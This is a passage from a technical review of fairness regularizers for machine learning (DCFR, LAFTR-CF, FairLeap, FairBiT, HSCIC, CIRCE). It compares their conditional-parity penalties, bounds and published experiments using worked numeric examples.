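The networks were small. On Adult, the encoder had one hidden layer of 60 units and the adversary one of 50, and on COMPAS each had 8. Every method was trained five times at each value of λ, which ranged from 0.1 to 20, and its accuracy and fairness gap on the test set were averaged over the five runs. The plotted Pareto front shows only the averages that no other setting beats on both accuracy and fairness. LAFTR and DCFR both used the squared error, so the choice of loss does not explain the differences between them.

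DCFR and LAFTR-CF reached similar conditional fairness gaps (ΔCF) on COMPAS, but DCFR was more accurate at a given gap. On the Dutch census and Adult, the two methods had similar accuracy at the gaps both reached, but DCFR also reached smaller gaps. This advantage was clearer on Adult. Xu and colleagues suggest that Adult's 14 occupations are a problem for LAFTR-CF, whose loss came from a setting with a single binary conditioning variable.

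The explanation is plausible, but three datasets cannot establish it because they differ in size, features, sensitive attribute and task as well as in the number of levels. A more direct test would keep one dataset and merge its occupations into two, four or eight groups. DCFR also differs from LAFTR-CF in both its weights and its adversary's input. Giving F to LAFTR-CF's adversary would have shown whether DCFR's weights help.

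The range of λ probably doesn't explain LAFTR-CF's larger gaps. On Adult, the surrogate's excess is at most about 0.11, so at λ = 20 DCFR's fairness term can vary by at most 2.2. The corresponding part of LAFTR-CF's loss, as printed, can be as large as 7, or 140 when multiplied by λ = 20. LAFTR-CF's penalty could therefore be heavier than DCFR's, yet LAFTR-CF still ended with a larger gap. Such a heavy penalty may itself have made training unstable.

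DCFR did as well as the specialized methods on demographic parity and equalized odds, and better on Adult for equalized odds and on COMPAS for demographic parity. Xu and colleagues credit DCFR's "strong expressive ability". That cannot explain the demographic parity result, where DCFR beat CFAIR and Edwards and Storkey's method, because DCFR with no conditioning variable is LAFTR with a rescaled penalty. CFAIR did so badly on Adult that its curve fell outside the plot. Xu and colleagues attribute this to its use of the balanced error rate on data in which only a quarter of people have the favourable outcome. Training with that error rate reduces errors on the smaller class but lowers overall accuracy, which is what the plots measure.

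The experiments omit an obvious baseline, training with ΔCF itself as the penalty. Xu and colleagues accept this as a training loss when F is categorical, as it is in all of these experiments. A batch of 512 from Adult averages about 37 people per occupation, and a batch of 256 from COMPAS averages 128 per charge degree. A designer could therefore compute most of the gaps, though those for the rarer occupations would be noisy. Without this baseline, readers can't tell from the published curves whether DCFR does any better than the simpler penalty.

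DCFR's main advantage is that it does not need people with matching values of F, but the experiments did not require this ability. The largest F had 14 levels, so Xu and colleagues could estimate p(F) by counting instead of fitting a regression. They say that DCFR can handle a continuous F such as income, and the theory supports this claim, but they did not train a model with one.

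## FairLeap and FairBiT: penalizing distances between conditional distributions

Ghassemi and colleagues come close to supplying the baseline missing from Xu and colleagues' experiments, a model trained with ΔCF itself as the penalty. Their two regularizers, FairLeap and FairBiT, compare the distributions of a model's output for men and for women, given the conditioning variable. Both penalize the output Ŷ directly, without an adversary or a representation Z. Ŷ can be a decision, a probability or an amount of money. Ghassemi and colleagues also object that DCFR minimizes the wrong quantity, so a small penalty can leave a large disparity.

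### The Wasserstein distance and its smooth approximation

Both methods rely on the Wasserstein distance, which measures the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into another. On the number line, sorting both groups and matching people of equal rank minimizes this movement. W₁ is the average absolute gap across ranks, as *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) explains, and W₂² is the average squared gap. If two men score 0.2 and 0.6 and two women score 0.3 and 0.7, W₁ is 0.1 and W₂² is 0.01. For yes-or-no decisions, with 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, both equal the difference between the two approval rates.

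The distance can be positive even when the group averages are equal. Suppose a bank gives every man a credit limit of $5,000, half of the women $2,000 and the other half $8,000. Both groups average $5,000, but W₁ between their distributions is $3,000.

In general, finding the cheapest plan means filling in a table with a row for every man and a column for every woman, where each entry is the amount of probability that moves between them. Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, notes that the usual solvers become prohibitively slow beyond a few hundred rows. His remedy is to add an entropy term that favours spreading each person's probability over many partners. The solution then comes from a short loop:

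1. Compute the cost c of moving probability between each man and each woman, and enter exp(−c/η) in the table, where η sets the amount of smoothing.
2. Rescale each row so that it sums to that man's share of the probability.
3. Rescale each column so that it sums to that woman's share.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until rows and columns both have the right sums, then multiply each entry by its cost and add up.

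Every step is a smooth function of the scores, so the whole loop is differentiable, as gradient descent requires. The running time grows roughly as n² log n for n people, according to *A Review on Modern Computational Optimal Transport Methods* (2020). Altschuler, Weed and Rigollet (2017) prove in *Near-linear time approximation algorithms for optimal transport via Sinkhorn iteration* that the method can approximate the true distance in time nearly linear in the number of table entries, n².

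Smoothing biases the estimated distance upward. With η = 0.1, the plan for the two men and two women above keeps about 95% of the probability on the equal-rank pairs and puts the rest on the unequal-rank pairs, which gives an estimated distance of 0.114 instead of 0.100. With η = 1, the estimate is 0.228, more than twice the true distance.

Ghassemi and colleagues justify the approximation partly by calling exact computation intractable. That is not so when the output is a single number, as in all their experiments, because sorting is enough. Shilova, Sakho and colleagues (2026), in *OT-FairBoost*, use this shortcut to add a W₂² penalty to gradient-boosted trees. For a man with score z, their gradient is

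$$\frac{2}{n_{\text{men}}}\,\big(z-T(z)\big),$$

where T(z) is the score of the woman at the same rank. Each training step therefore pulls a person's score towards that of their counterpart in the other group.

### FairLeap

FairLeap computes the distance between the groups at each level of F and takes a weighted average:

$$L_{\text{FairLeap}}=\sum_f q(f)\;W_1\big(P(\hat Y\mid S=0,F=f),\;P(\hat Y\mid S=1,F=f)\big).$$

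The designer chooses the weights q(f), which add up to 1. Ghassemi and colleagues try three choices:

- equal weights for all levels;
- the share of the population at each level, P(F=f);
- the average of the share of men and the share of women at each level.

FairLeap equals ΔCF when it uses population weights and the decisions are yes-or-no. With predicted probabilities, it is stricter than a smoothed ΔCF because it compares the whole distribution of probabilities at each level, not just the averages.

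The choice of weights can matter a good deal. In the interview example, the gaps were 10 points for office jobs and 40 points for construction jobs. Equal weights and population weights both give 25 points, since the two jobs attract equal numbers of applicants. The third choice gives 21.2 points, because 91% of the women applied for office jobs, which raises the weight of the smaller gap. DCFR's overlap weights give 14.8 points. Equal weights are risky when levels differ greatly in size, and this risk also applies to LAFTR-CF.

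FairLeap trains the model on the entire dataset, but its penalty, like ΔCF, requires men and women at the same level of F in the same batch. Ghassemi and colleagues say that FairLeap works even when F has many levels, because it uses the entire dataset. However, they concede the penalty's requirement when they assume that F is discrete, or that the designer has divided it into bins, and say that any method for conditional parity requires several samples per level, although DCFR does not.

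Small samples inflate the Wasserstein distance, as they do ΔCF. If the scores of men and women at some level follow the same uniform distribution between 0 and 1, the true distance is zero. But the measured W₁ averages about 0.06 between fifty men and fifty women, and 0.33 between one man and one woman.

Sparse levels cause no trouble when F has only a few values and the dataset is large. Equalized odds, which conditions on Y, is such a case. Shilova and colleagues penalize the distance between the distributions of predictions for men and women with the same outcome. They test this on 34,003 census records from Tennessee, where the task is to predict incomes above $50,000. The penalty cut the equalized odds gap from 22.7 to 3.1 points, while the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random high earner above a random low earner, stayed at 88.5%. FairGBM, which constrains the error rates of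 boosted trees, left a gap of 9.2 points.

### FairBiT

FairBiT replaces the weighted average with a second transport problem, this time between levels of F. Imagine pairing each man with a woman, where both F and Ŷ may differ within a pair. The *bi-causal transport distance* charges C times the squared difference in F, plus the squared difference in Ŷ, and looks for the cheapest pairing under one restriction. The income level of a man's partner may depend on his own income level but not on his own output, and the same applies to women. Without this restriction, a plan could hide a disparity by sending the rejected high-income men to one level and the approved ones to another. (This C is a constant that the designer picks, unrelated to the one in DCFR's loss.)

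Under that restriction, the distance takes a nested form:

$$\min_\pi\sum_{f,f'}\pi(f,f')\Big[C\,(f-f')^2+W_2^2\big(P(\hat Y\mid S=1,F=f),\,P(\hat Y\mid S=0,F=f')\big)\Big].$$

Here π(f, f′) is the probability mass that the plan moves from men at level f to women at level f′. The program runs the Sinkhorn loop once for each pair of levels to get the inner distances, then once more on the table of levels.

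A large C is meant to prevent comparisons between people at different levels. Moving probability to another level adds a penalty of at least C times the smallest squared distance between levels. A better match in outputs can reduce the total by at most the largest squared difference between two outputs. If C exceeds this largest squared difference divided by the smallest squared distance between levels, moving between levels never lowers the total, and Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that FairBiT then equals a disparity that only compares people within levels. With incomes numbered 1, 2 and 3 and outputs between 0 and 1, any C above 1 is large enough.

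The proof assumes that a plan with no movement between levels exists, which requires men and women to have the same distribution of F. In the loan table at the start, 10% of men but 60% of women have high incomes, so at least half of the probability has to change level, however large C is. When C is large, the optimal plan is therefore the one with the lowest income cost. With squared costs, this plan matches men and women in order of income, starting with the poorest. The next table shows the results of this plan for the original lender, who favours men by 20 points at every income, and for the fair lender from an earlier section, who approves 70%, 50% and 30% of applicants with high, medium and low incomes regardless of sex.

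| Share matched | Men's income | Women's income | Gap, lender favouring men | Gap, fair lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Low | Low | 0.2 | 0 |
| 30% | Low | Medium | 0 | 0.2 |
| 20% | Low | High | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 30% | Medium | High | 0 | 0.2 |
| 10% | High | High | 0.2 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | | | 0.08 | 0.20 |

The transport cost between incomes is the same for both lenders, so it does not affect the comparison. The fair lender gets the higher penalty because FairBiT compares poor men with rich women and counts the legitimate effect of income as a disparity. FairLeap with population weights gives a penalty of 0.20 to the lender who favours men and 0 to the fair one. In this example, FairBiT can reach its minimum only if the lender approves the same share of applicants at every income, a much stricter condition than conditional parity.

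When men and women have the same distribution of F, no probability needs to move between levels, and FairBiT reduces to a population-weighted average of W₂² over the levels. This is the same as FairLeap with squared distances, but it takes more computation. For a batch of 500 men and 500 women spread evenly over ten levels, FairLeap compares the groups in ten tables of 50 by 50 entries, or 25,000 entries in total. FairBiT needs a table for each of the 100 pairs of levels, or 250,000 entries. In general, the computation grows as n² for FairBiT and as n² divided by the number of levels for FairLeap.

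### Does a small DCFR penalty mean a small disparity?

Ghassemi and colleagues prove that DCFR's penalty equals the average positive part of P(S=1 | Z,F) − P(S=1 | F). From this they argue that the penalty does not bound the disparity. It is zero when conditional parity holds, but a small positive value does not guarantee a small disparity. They illustrate this with a loan example that has no conditioning variable, in which the disparity for a given penalty grows as the proportions of men and women become more unequal.

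If there is no F and a share r of the people are men, the overlap-weighted formula gives a penalty of r(1 − r) times the disparity for a yes-or-no decision.

| Share of men | Disparity divided by penalty |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 90% | 11.1 |
| 99% | 101 |

So the objection is correct if nothing limits the imbalance, since no single multiple of the penalty bounds the disparity on every dataset. The imbalance in a particular dataset is usually limited, and then the earlier bound applies, so ΔCF is at most the penalty divided by the smallest value of p(F)(1 − p(F)). The designer can estimate that value before training because it depends only on S and F.

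The loan example is less relevant to training than it seems. A designer works with one dataset, which has one value of r, and for that dataset the penalty is proportional to the disparity, so a larger λ makes up for the small factor. The objection matters in practice when the proportions differ between levels, because then the penalty can fall while most of ΔCF remains, as in the interview example. The squared-error loss that DCFR actually minimizes reduces this problem but does not remove it.

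Similar factors appear in transport-based measures. In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) study predictions of students' grades, conditional on a latent ability V. They measure unfairness at each ability level by the smallest possible average squared Wasserstein distance from the groups' predictions to a common distribution, weighting each group by its population share. For two groups with shares r and 1 − r, this equals r(1 − r)W₂², where W₂ is the distance between the two groups' predictions. The factor r(1 − r) is harmless there because they assume that ability is independent of sex, so r is the same at every level.

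DCFR's value does not depend on which group carries the label 1, as the symmetry of Q showed earlier, so Ghassemi and colleagues are mistaken on this part of their objection. Suppose 90% of applicants are men, and a lender approves 60% of men and 40% of women. With men as group 1, the positive part comes from approvals. An approval raises the probability that an applicant is a man from 0.900 to 0.931, and multiplying this increase by the 58% of applicants who are approved gives 0.018. With women as group 1, the positive part comes from refusals. A refusal raises the probability that an applicant is a woman from 0.100 to 0.143, and multiplying this increase by the 42% who are refused also gives 0.018.

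Their graph of the loan example also does not match their own formula. It plots DCFR penalties on an axis that runs to 0.8, but the penalty in the formula cannot exceed 0.25. It also shows a 45-degree line when there are as many men as women, but the formula makes the disparity four times the penalty in that case. The plotted values must follow a different normalization. Correcting this does not change the general pattern that imbalance makes the line steeper.

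Their separate point about continuous outputs does not depend on imbalance. FairLeap measures how far apart two groups' outputs are, while DCFR measures how well the group can be predicted from Z. Suppose a bank has as many male as female customers, there is no conditioning variable, and Z is the credit limit. If 1% of men get a limit of $1,010,000 and everybody else gets $10,000, the groups differ by $10,000 on average, but DCFR's penalty is only 0.0025. If every man gets $10,000 and every woman $10,001, the difference is trivial, yet the penalty takes its maximum value of 0.25. For an output with a limited range, such as a probability, the total variation distance times the range is an upper bound on W₁, which limits how much DCFR can understate a difference like the one in the first example. An amount of money may have no such range.

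A small FairLeap penalty can also be misleading if someone later turns the scores into decisions. If every man scores 0.501, every woman scores 0.499, and the lender approves anyone above 0.5, W₁ is only 0.002 but the gap in approval rates is 100 percentage points. DCFR would give this model the highest possible penalty. Ghassemi and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance because closeness in this sense is known to carry over to downstream tasks, but this holds only for tasks in which a small change in the score has a small effect, which rules out decisions based on a cut-off.

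### The four-dataset comparison

Ghassemi and colleagues compared the methods on two classification tasks, Adult and a survey of drug use, and two regression tasks, one on law students and one on crime rates in US communities. All methods used networks with two hidden layers of 50 and 20 units, and results were averaged over ten runs. The baselines included DCFR, adversarial debiasing, a method that repairs the input data before training, a Wasserstein penalty that does not use F, and a model that takes only F as input.

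FairBiT had settings on the Pareto front for all four datasets when disparity was measured with the FairBiT measure, as did FairLeap with equal weights under the FairLeap measure. DCFR reached the front only on the law school data, under the FairLeap measure. With repaired inputs, predictions were about as good as with no fairness method, but they were not conditionally fair.

The FairBiT measure is questionable when the groups differ in F. Ghassemi and colleagues subtract the fixed cost of moving between levels before they report it, but the measure still compares people at different levels. The FairLeap measure avoids this problem, and the FairBiT penalty also scored well on it. This is plausible despite the lender example, because a penalty that pushes all approval rates together also closes the gaps within levels. However, it can reduce accuracy more than conditional parity requires.

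Over ten runs each on Adult, DCFR at λ = 5 had a mean AUC of 0.76 (standard deviation 0.11), and FairBiT at its second-largest λ had a mean of 0.83 (standard deviation 0.02). The difference of 0.07 is about twice its standard error. DCFR's spread is more striking than its average, since some of its models must have predicted far worse than others trained the same way.

DCFR's disparity on Adult also rose again at large values of λ. Weights that neglect unbalanced levels could leave a disparity at moderate λ, but they do not explain this rise, because conditional parity holds at every level at the minimum of the penalty, whatever the weights. A disparity that grows with λ suggests that training failed to reach the minimum, most likely because the adversary fell behind the encoder. The results are therefore stronger evidence against DCFR's training procedure on this data than against the quantity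 it penalizes.

The modified version of adversarial debiasing supports the same conclusion. Its adversary guesses S from the model's output, and Ghassemi and colleagues also gave it F. They say only that this may encourage conditional parity, because an adversary that knows F can usually guess S to some extent anyway. A stronger justification is possible, because the best adversary that receives F has its highest loss exactly at conditional parity, under log loss as well as DCFR's squared error. Even so, the method had poor accuracy and poor conditional fairness on three of the four datasets. It has no λ to adjust, and the result depends on the adversary's architecture.

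The Wasserstein penalty that ignores F gave results close to the front on both classification tasks. Conditional and unconditional disparities seem to have fallen together there, so these tasks can't have been a hard test of conditioning.

Some of the reported numbers are hard to use. In the appendix, the equal-weights disparity seems to be an average over levels for the unregularized and repaired models but a sum over levels for the others. If so, readers who compare the raw figures would underestimate how much the regularizers helped. The λ values listed in the text also differ from those in the results.

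The experiments did not favour DCFR's strengths. The Adult experiment used a subsample of 5,000 people, whereas Xu and colleagues trained on 30,162, and a small sample hampers adversarial training more than it hampers a penalty computed by sorting scores. Ghassemi and colleagues also divided continuous conditioning variables into deciles, so DCFR's ability to handle a continuous F was again not tested. Training times ranged from under ten minutes to about two hours. A practical advantage of FairLeap and FairBiT is that the deployed model does not need anyone's sex or race as an input. In banks that keep this information from model developers, a separate team with access to it can compute the penalty's gradient during training and pass it to them. DCFR can also run without S at deployment, but with some loss of accuracy.

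Binning makes the transport penalties possible for a continuous F, but the right number of bins depends on the data. Generali Lince and colleagues study this choice for a method that adjusts an existing model's predictions instead of adding a penalty. Within each interval of V, the method finds a student's rank in their own group and returns the average, across groups, of the predictions at that rank. The intervals must be narrow enough that students in each have similar ability, but wide enough to contain enough students to estimate the ranks. To balance the two sources of error, they increase the number of intervals roughly with the cube root of the sample size n, and prove that the remaining unfairness shrinks at a rate of about n^(−1/3). Suppose there are two groups, V runs from 0 to 1, and the share of students below any given score changes by at most one percentage point when V changes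 by 0.01. Their formula then gives 12 intervals for 5,000 students and 23 for 40,000.

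## HSCIC and CIRCE: kernel penalties without an adversary

DCFR can handle a continuous F, but its adversary may fall behind the encoder. FairLeap and FairBiT have no adversary, but they need several people at the same level of F. Kernel penalties avoid both problems. They use a class of test functions in which the worst-case function has a closed form, so only the encoder and predictor need training.

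### The worst test function as a formula

DCFR's penalty is the largest value of Q(h) = E[(S − p(F)) h(Z,F)] over all functions h between 0 and 1. A kernel penalty restricts h differently. Multiply a kernel on Z by a kernel on F, so that two people count as similar only if they are similar in both. The product has a feature map φ(Z,F), and every function that the kernel can represent is an inner product of φ(z,f) with some fixed vector h. If that vector may have length at most 1, then

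$$Q(h)=\langle h,v\rangle,\qquad v=E\big[(S-p(F))\,\varphi(Z,F)\big].$$

This inner product is largest when h points in the same direction as v, and its value is then the length of v. The square of that length requires only similarities between pairs of people:

$$\|v\|^2=E\big[(S-p(F))(S'-p(F'))\,k_Z(Z,Z')\,k_F(F,F')\big],$$

where the primes mark a second person drawn at random. The best test function is positive at values of (Z, F) where men are more common than F alone predicts, and negative where they are less common. DCFR's ideal adversary follows the same pattern, but it jumps from 0 to 1 where the kernel's function changes smoothly.

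In the loan table at the start, one in seven high-income applicants is a man, so a man's residual S − p(F) is 6/7 and a woman's is −1/7. Among high-income pairs with the same decision, a pair of men adds 36/49 to the sum, a pair of women adds 1/49, and a mixed pair subtracts 6/49. If the decision does not depend on sex at that income, these contributions average to zero. If men get more approvals than women, same-sex pairs share a decision more often than they otherwise would, and the average is positive.

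For a binary S, ‖v‖² is the Conditional Independence Regression CovariancE (CIRCE), which Pogodin and colleagues proposed in the 2022 paper that also proves Daudin's theorem. CIRCE and DCFR therefore both require S − p(F) to be uncorrelated with every function of Z and F, but they measure violations differently.

### Conditional mean embeddings

When S has more than two values, a residual based on its mean can miss a dependence, as in the earlier example of people aged 50 and people equally likely to be 20 or 80. A kernel on S solves this by replacing the mean of S with the mean of all its features, called the conditional mean embedding:

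$$\mu_{S|F}(f)=E[\varphi(S)\mid F=f].$$

For a binary S and a matching kernel (1 for equal values, 0 otherwise), the embedding is the pair p(f) and 1 − p(f). With a Gaussian kernel, the embedding determines the whole conditional distribution. If the length scale is ten years, the squared distance between the embeddings of the two age groups is 1.48, although the groups have equal means.

*When Covariance Is Not Enough* (2026) uses simulated gene-expression data to show that such features matter in practice for plain independence. Each donor has a random pattern across 150 genes that is three times as strong in one tissue. The patterns average to zero, so tissue and gene expression have zero covariance, even though the variance differs ninefold. A covariance penalty failed at every strength, but adding a normalized HSIC penalty recovered the donor-specific effect.

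The usual estimate of a conditional mean embedding comes from kernel ridge regression. Let K_F be the table of similarities between the F values of M people, and k(f) the list of their similarities to a value f. Then

$$\hat\mu_{S|F}(f)=\sum_i w_i(f)\,\varphi(s_i),\qquad w(f)=(K_F+\rho I)^{-1}k(f).$$

The ridge parameter ρ limits overfitting by shrinking the weights. With a matching kernel on F, each of the n people at level f has weight 1/(n + ρ) and everyone else has weight zero. For a level with nine men and one woman and ρ = 1, the estimated shares are 82% and 9%, which add up to 91% instead of 100%. Such errors matter most at levels with few people.

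Park and Muandet (2020), in *A Measure-Theoretic Approach to Kernel Conditional Mean Embeddings*, prove that with rich, bounded kernels and a suitable schedule for ρ, the regression's prediction error approaches the lowest possible value for any joint distribution. The squared prediction error is the noise variance plus the squared distance between the estimated and true embeddings, so that distance must go to zero. This is stronger than their stated conclusion, which is that the embedding's squared error ends up at most slightly above the noise variance.

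### HSCIC and its three regressions

Park and Muandet use these embeddings to define the Hilbert-Schmidt conditional independence criterion (HSCIC):

$$\mathrm{HSCIC}(f)=\big\|\mu_{ZS|F}(f)-\mu_{Z|F}(f)\otimes\mu_{S|F}(f)\big\|.$$

The first term averages every product of a feature of Z and a feature of S over people with F = f. The second term, where ⊗ forms all such products, is the value the first would take if Z and S were independent given F = f. With rich kernels, HSCIC is zero at almost every f exactly when Z ⊥ S | F. *On Distance and Kernel Measures of Conditional Independence* (2019) independently proposed a similar measure under the same name.

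When the decision and the sensitive attribute are both binary, HSCIC(f) with matching kernels is 2p(f)(1 − p(f)) times the gap between the groups at level f. Its average over the population is therefore twice the DCFR penalty L_fair. For the lender who favours men by 20 points, this average is about 0.064. However, Park and Muandet's closed-form formula estimates the square of HSCIC, so a penalty that uses it directly shrinks faster as the gap closes.

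Estimating HSCIC requires three regressions on F: one for the features of Z, one for the features of S and one for their products. The first and third involve Z, so their targets change whenever the encoder does. The weights w depend only on F, so they need computing only once for a fixed set of people. But using 5,000 held-out people in the regressions would mean running all 5,000 through the encoder again at every step. In practice, the regressions use only the few hundred people in the mini-batch.

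Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, use HSCIC as a training penalty. They aim for counterfactual invariance, meaning that the distribution of a person's prediction would stay the same if, say, their sex had been different. They identify causal assumptions under which a conditional independence guarantees this, one of which is that the designer knows the causal graph. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021), which used an earlier kernel penalty, had already noted that the right independence to enforce depends on the causal structure. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) adds that, without strong assumptions, conditional independences provide little information about how close a predictor is to counterfactual invariance.

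Quinzan and colleagues also tested their method on Adult, with gender and age together as the sensitive attribute. As the penalty weight grew, accuracy fell and then leveled off. When almost no counterfactual variation remained, accuracy was comparable to that of a baseline that uses only attributes unaffected by gender and age. Their causal model is an estimate, since nobody can observe what a person's record would have been with a different gender.

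The match with that baseline is unsurprising. The theorem requires the prediction to be independent of gender, age and other attributes such as education, occupation and working hours, given the conditioning variables. A prediction computed from all these attributes can satisfy this exactly only if it is a function of the conditioning variables alone. Conditional parity is much less strict, because it allows a prediction to depend on occupation as long as the prediction carries no further information about gender. The Adult result therefore does not show how well HSCIC reduces ΔCF while preserving accuracy.

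### CIRCE: one regression, done once

CIRCE avoids both regressions that involve Z. It builds on Daudin's one-sided condition, which centres only the function h(S,F) and leaves g(Z) unchanged.

*Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (2022) penalized the simplest case, in which g and h are the variables themselves and the conditioning variable is categorical. The paper notes that its condition is necessary but not sufficient for conditional independence.

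Pogodin and colleagues use a whole space of functions. They take the features φ(Z) for g, and all products of a feature of S and a feature of F for h. The features of F are constant once F is known, so only those of S need centring. This gives the CIRCE operator, here with the letters Z, S and F in place of the paper's φ(X), Z and Y:

$$C=E\Big[\varphi(Z)\otimes\varphi(F)\otimes\big(\varphi(S)-\mu_{S|F}(F)\big)\Big].$$

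C is a possibly infinite table of the average product for every combination of features. CIRCE is its squared Hilbert-Schmidt norm, the sum of the squares of all its entries. This sum can be computed with a formula, while finding the single worst pair of functions g and h would require solving an eigenvalue problem.

If Z ⊥ S | F, every entry of C is zero because the residual of φ(S) averages to zero given Z and F. The converse requires kernels that can approximate any square-integrable function, as Gaussian kernels can. If C is zero, Daudin's condition holds for every function the kernels can represent, and therefore for every square-integrable function, which implies conditional independence.

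For a mini-batch of B people, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CIRCE}}=\frac{1}{B(B-1)}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(K_Z\,(K_F\odot K_S^c)\big),$$

where K_Z and K_F are tables of similarities, K_S^c is the table of inner products between the S residuals, and ⊙ multiplies two tables entry by entry. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Set aside M people and regress the features of S on F by kernel ridge regression. Choose ρ and the length scale of the kernel on F by leave-one-out error, which measures how well the regression predicts each person from all the others. A formula gives this error without refitting the regression M times.
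2. Store the inverse matrix from the regression.
3. For each mini-batch, compute Z with the current encoder, then fill in K_Z, K_F and K_S^c. The stored matrix supplies the predictions that the residuals need.
4. Multiply the three tables entry by entry, add up the result and divide by B(B − 1).
5. Take a gradient step on the prediction loss plus λ times CIRCE.

The sum includes each person's pairing with themselves, which biases the estimate upward. With a Gaussian kernel on Z, each person's similarity to themselves is always 1, so these terms do not depend on the encoder and have no effect on the gradient. They would still mislead someone who used the estimate to monitor fairness.

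Pogodin and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate shrinks at the rate

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt B}+\frac{1}{M^{(\beta-1)/(2(\beta+q))}},$$

where β, between 1 and 2, measures how smoothly the embedding varies with F, and q depends on the kernel on F. In the best case, with a Gaussian kernel, the second term is close to M^(−1/4). Halving it takes 16 times as many held-out people, whereas halving the first takes a batch four times as large. The second term also matters more in training. The errors from different batches partly cancel over thousands of steps, but the regression error is the same at every step.

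That error can make a fair model worse. The fair lender from the earlier examples has approval rates that depend on income but not on sex. Suppose the regression overestimates the share of men at high incomes and is correct elsewhere. Pogodin and colleagues also give a centred version of CIRCE, which subtracts the average features of Z. With matching kernels, that version would be positive for this lender and would fall as the high-income approval rate moved from 70% towards the overall 50%. The lender could therefore reduce its penalty by ignoring income, without becoming any fairer. DCFR's original penalty does not have this problem, because the encoder cannot reduce the false penalty that such an error creates.

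### What a small value guarantees

The units of a kernel penalty depend on the kernel, so a designer needs a way to translate the penalty into gaps between groups. For plain independence, *FairSplit* proves that the demographic parity gap is at most a constant times the square root of HSIC, computed with linear kernels. For two groups with shares p and 1 − p, the constant is 1/(√2 p(1 − p)). It is 2.8 when the groups are equal in size and 14.9 when one of them makes up 5% of the population. The same factor weakened DCFR's guarantee.

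A similar calculation works for CIRCE when S and the decision are binary with linear kernels, and F is categorical with a matching kernel:

$$\mathrm{CIRCE}=\sum_f P(F=f)^2\,p(f)^2(1-p(f))^2\,\mathrm{gap}(f)^2.$$

The size of each level enters CIRCE squared, because two people drawn at random must both belong to it. In the firm with 900 applicants for sales jobs and 100 for legal jobs, half men in each, a gap in sales counts nine times as much as the same gap in legal in ΔCF, and 81 times as much in CIRCE. In the interview example, where the two jobs have equal numbers of applicants, construction accounts for 80% of ΔCF, 43% of DCFR's original penalty and 37% of CIRCE.

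The guarantee also weakens as the number of levels grows. If F has L levels and the smaller group makes up at least a fraction m of each, then

$$\Delta CF\le\frac{\sqrt{L}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{CIRCE}}}{m(1-m)}.$$

The 14 occupations in the Adult dataset add a factor of 3.7. When F is categorical, a designer can remove the squared level sizes by dividing each similarity k_F(f, f′) by the square root of P(f)P(f′). Rare levels then count in proportion to their size, though the estimates for them become noisier.

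### Choosing the kernels and λ

The value of CIRCE also depends on the scale of Z. Suppose Z takes two values one unit apart, and the kernel on Z is Gaussian with length scale 1. If the encoder moves the values to 0.1 apart, CIRCE falls by a factor of 79. But the predictor can multiply Z by ten and make the same decisions, so every fairness gap stays the same. DCFR's penalty does not have this problem because total variation distance does not change when Z is rescaled. Normalizing Z would fix the problem in CIRCE, as would setting the length scale to the median distance between people's Z values in each batch. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) notes that this median heuristic is common practice for kernel penalties.

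In CIRCE, the kernel on F determines both how the regression predicts S and which pairs of people count in the penalty. Step 1 chooses the kernel's length scale only for the regression. As He and colleagues showed for KCI, this may be the wrong scale for detecting dependence. For example, if women make up about half the applicants at every income, a very wide kernel predicts sex as well as any other, so the leave-one-out error is no lower for the narrower kernel that the penalty requires. Using a separate, narrower kernel for the penalty would avoid this.

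Quinzan and colleagues recommend searching for the penalty weight λ. The designer trains a model with no penalty, decides how much performance to give up (for example, at most a 5% drop in accuracy), and finds the largest λ that stays within that tolerance, trying values from 0.0001 to 10,000. This limits the loss of accuracy but not the unfairness that remains. Someone with a legal limit on ΔCF should instead look for the smallest λ that meets the limit on validation data.

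### CIRCE's experiments

Pogodin and colleagues compared CIRCE with HSCIC and with GCM, which penalizes the covariance between ordinary residuals. Their synthetic data have a conditioning variable F, an attribute S that equals F² plus noise, a third variable that depends on both, and a target that depends on all three. They trained on 8,000 examples and tested on 2,000. They measured invariance with the variance of counterfactuals (VCF) from Quinzan and colleagues. For each test example, they changed S in the known causal model and computed the variance of the predictions, then averaged it over examples.

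| Penalty | Squared error, case 1 | VCF, case 1 | Squared error, case 2 | VCF, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0002 | 0.18 | 0.027 | 0.26 |
| GCM | 0.198 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.169 | 9.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| HSCIC | 0.197 | 2.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.168 | 3.1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| CIRCE | 0.197 | 8.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.168 | 7.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |

All three penalties nearly eliminated the effect of S and reduced accuracy by almost the same amount, so these cases do not favour CIRCE. The second case is also a weak test because a model that always predicts the average may do at least as well as the penalized models. The team normalized the data to a variance of 1, and if that includes the target, such a model has a squared error of about 1 and a VCF of zero.

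The methods differed more when the variables had up to 20 dimensions. When S had many dimensions, CIRCE and HSCIC had similar trade-offs between accuracy and invariance, and GCM lost more accuracy for the same invariance. When F had many dimensions, HSCIC got worse as F gained dimensions and failed completely at 20, while CIRCE still did better than GCM. This supports moving the regressions out of the mini-batch, since regression on F is hardest when F has many dimensions.

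The image experiments used dSprites, a collection of simple drawn shapes. The network predicted a shape's vertical position, and the penalty required its output to be independent of horizontal position given the true vertical position. In the training images the two positions were correlated, and noise made the vertical position harder to read. A network could therefore lower its error by using the horizontal position, a shortcut that fails on test images where the two are unrelated. The experiments used 589,824 training images, 5,898 held-out images for the regression, and ten runs per setting.

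When the relationship between the positions was linear, CIRCE performed about as well as GCM and better than HSCIC on the test images. In a second version, the horizontal position in the image depended on the square of the recorded attribute. The ordinary residual is uncorrelated with that square, so GCM could not detect the shortcut. CIRCE did best on this version, followed by HSCIC. Reusing the held-out images for training made little difference.

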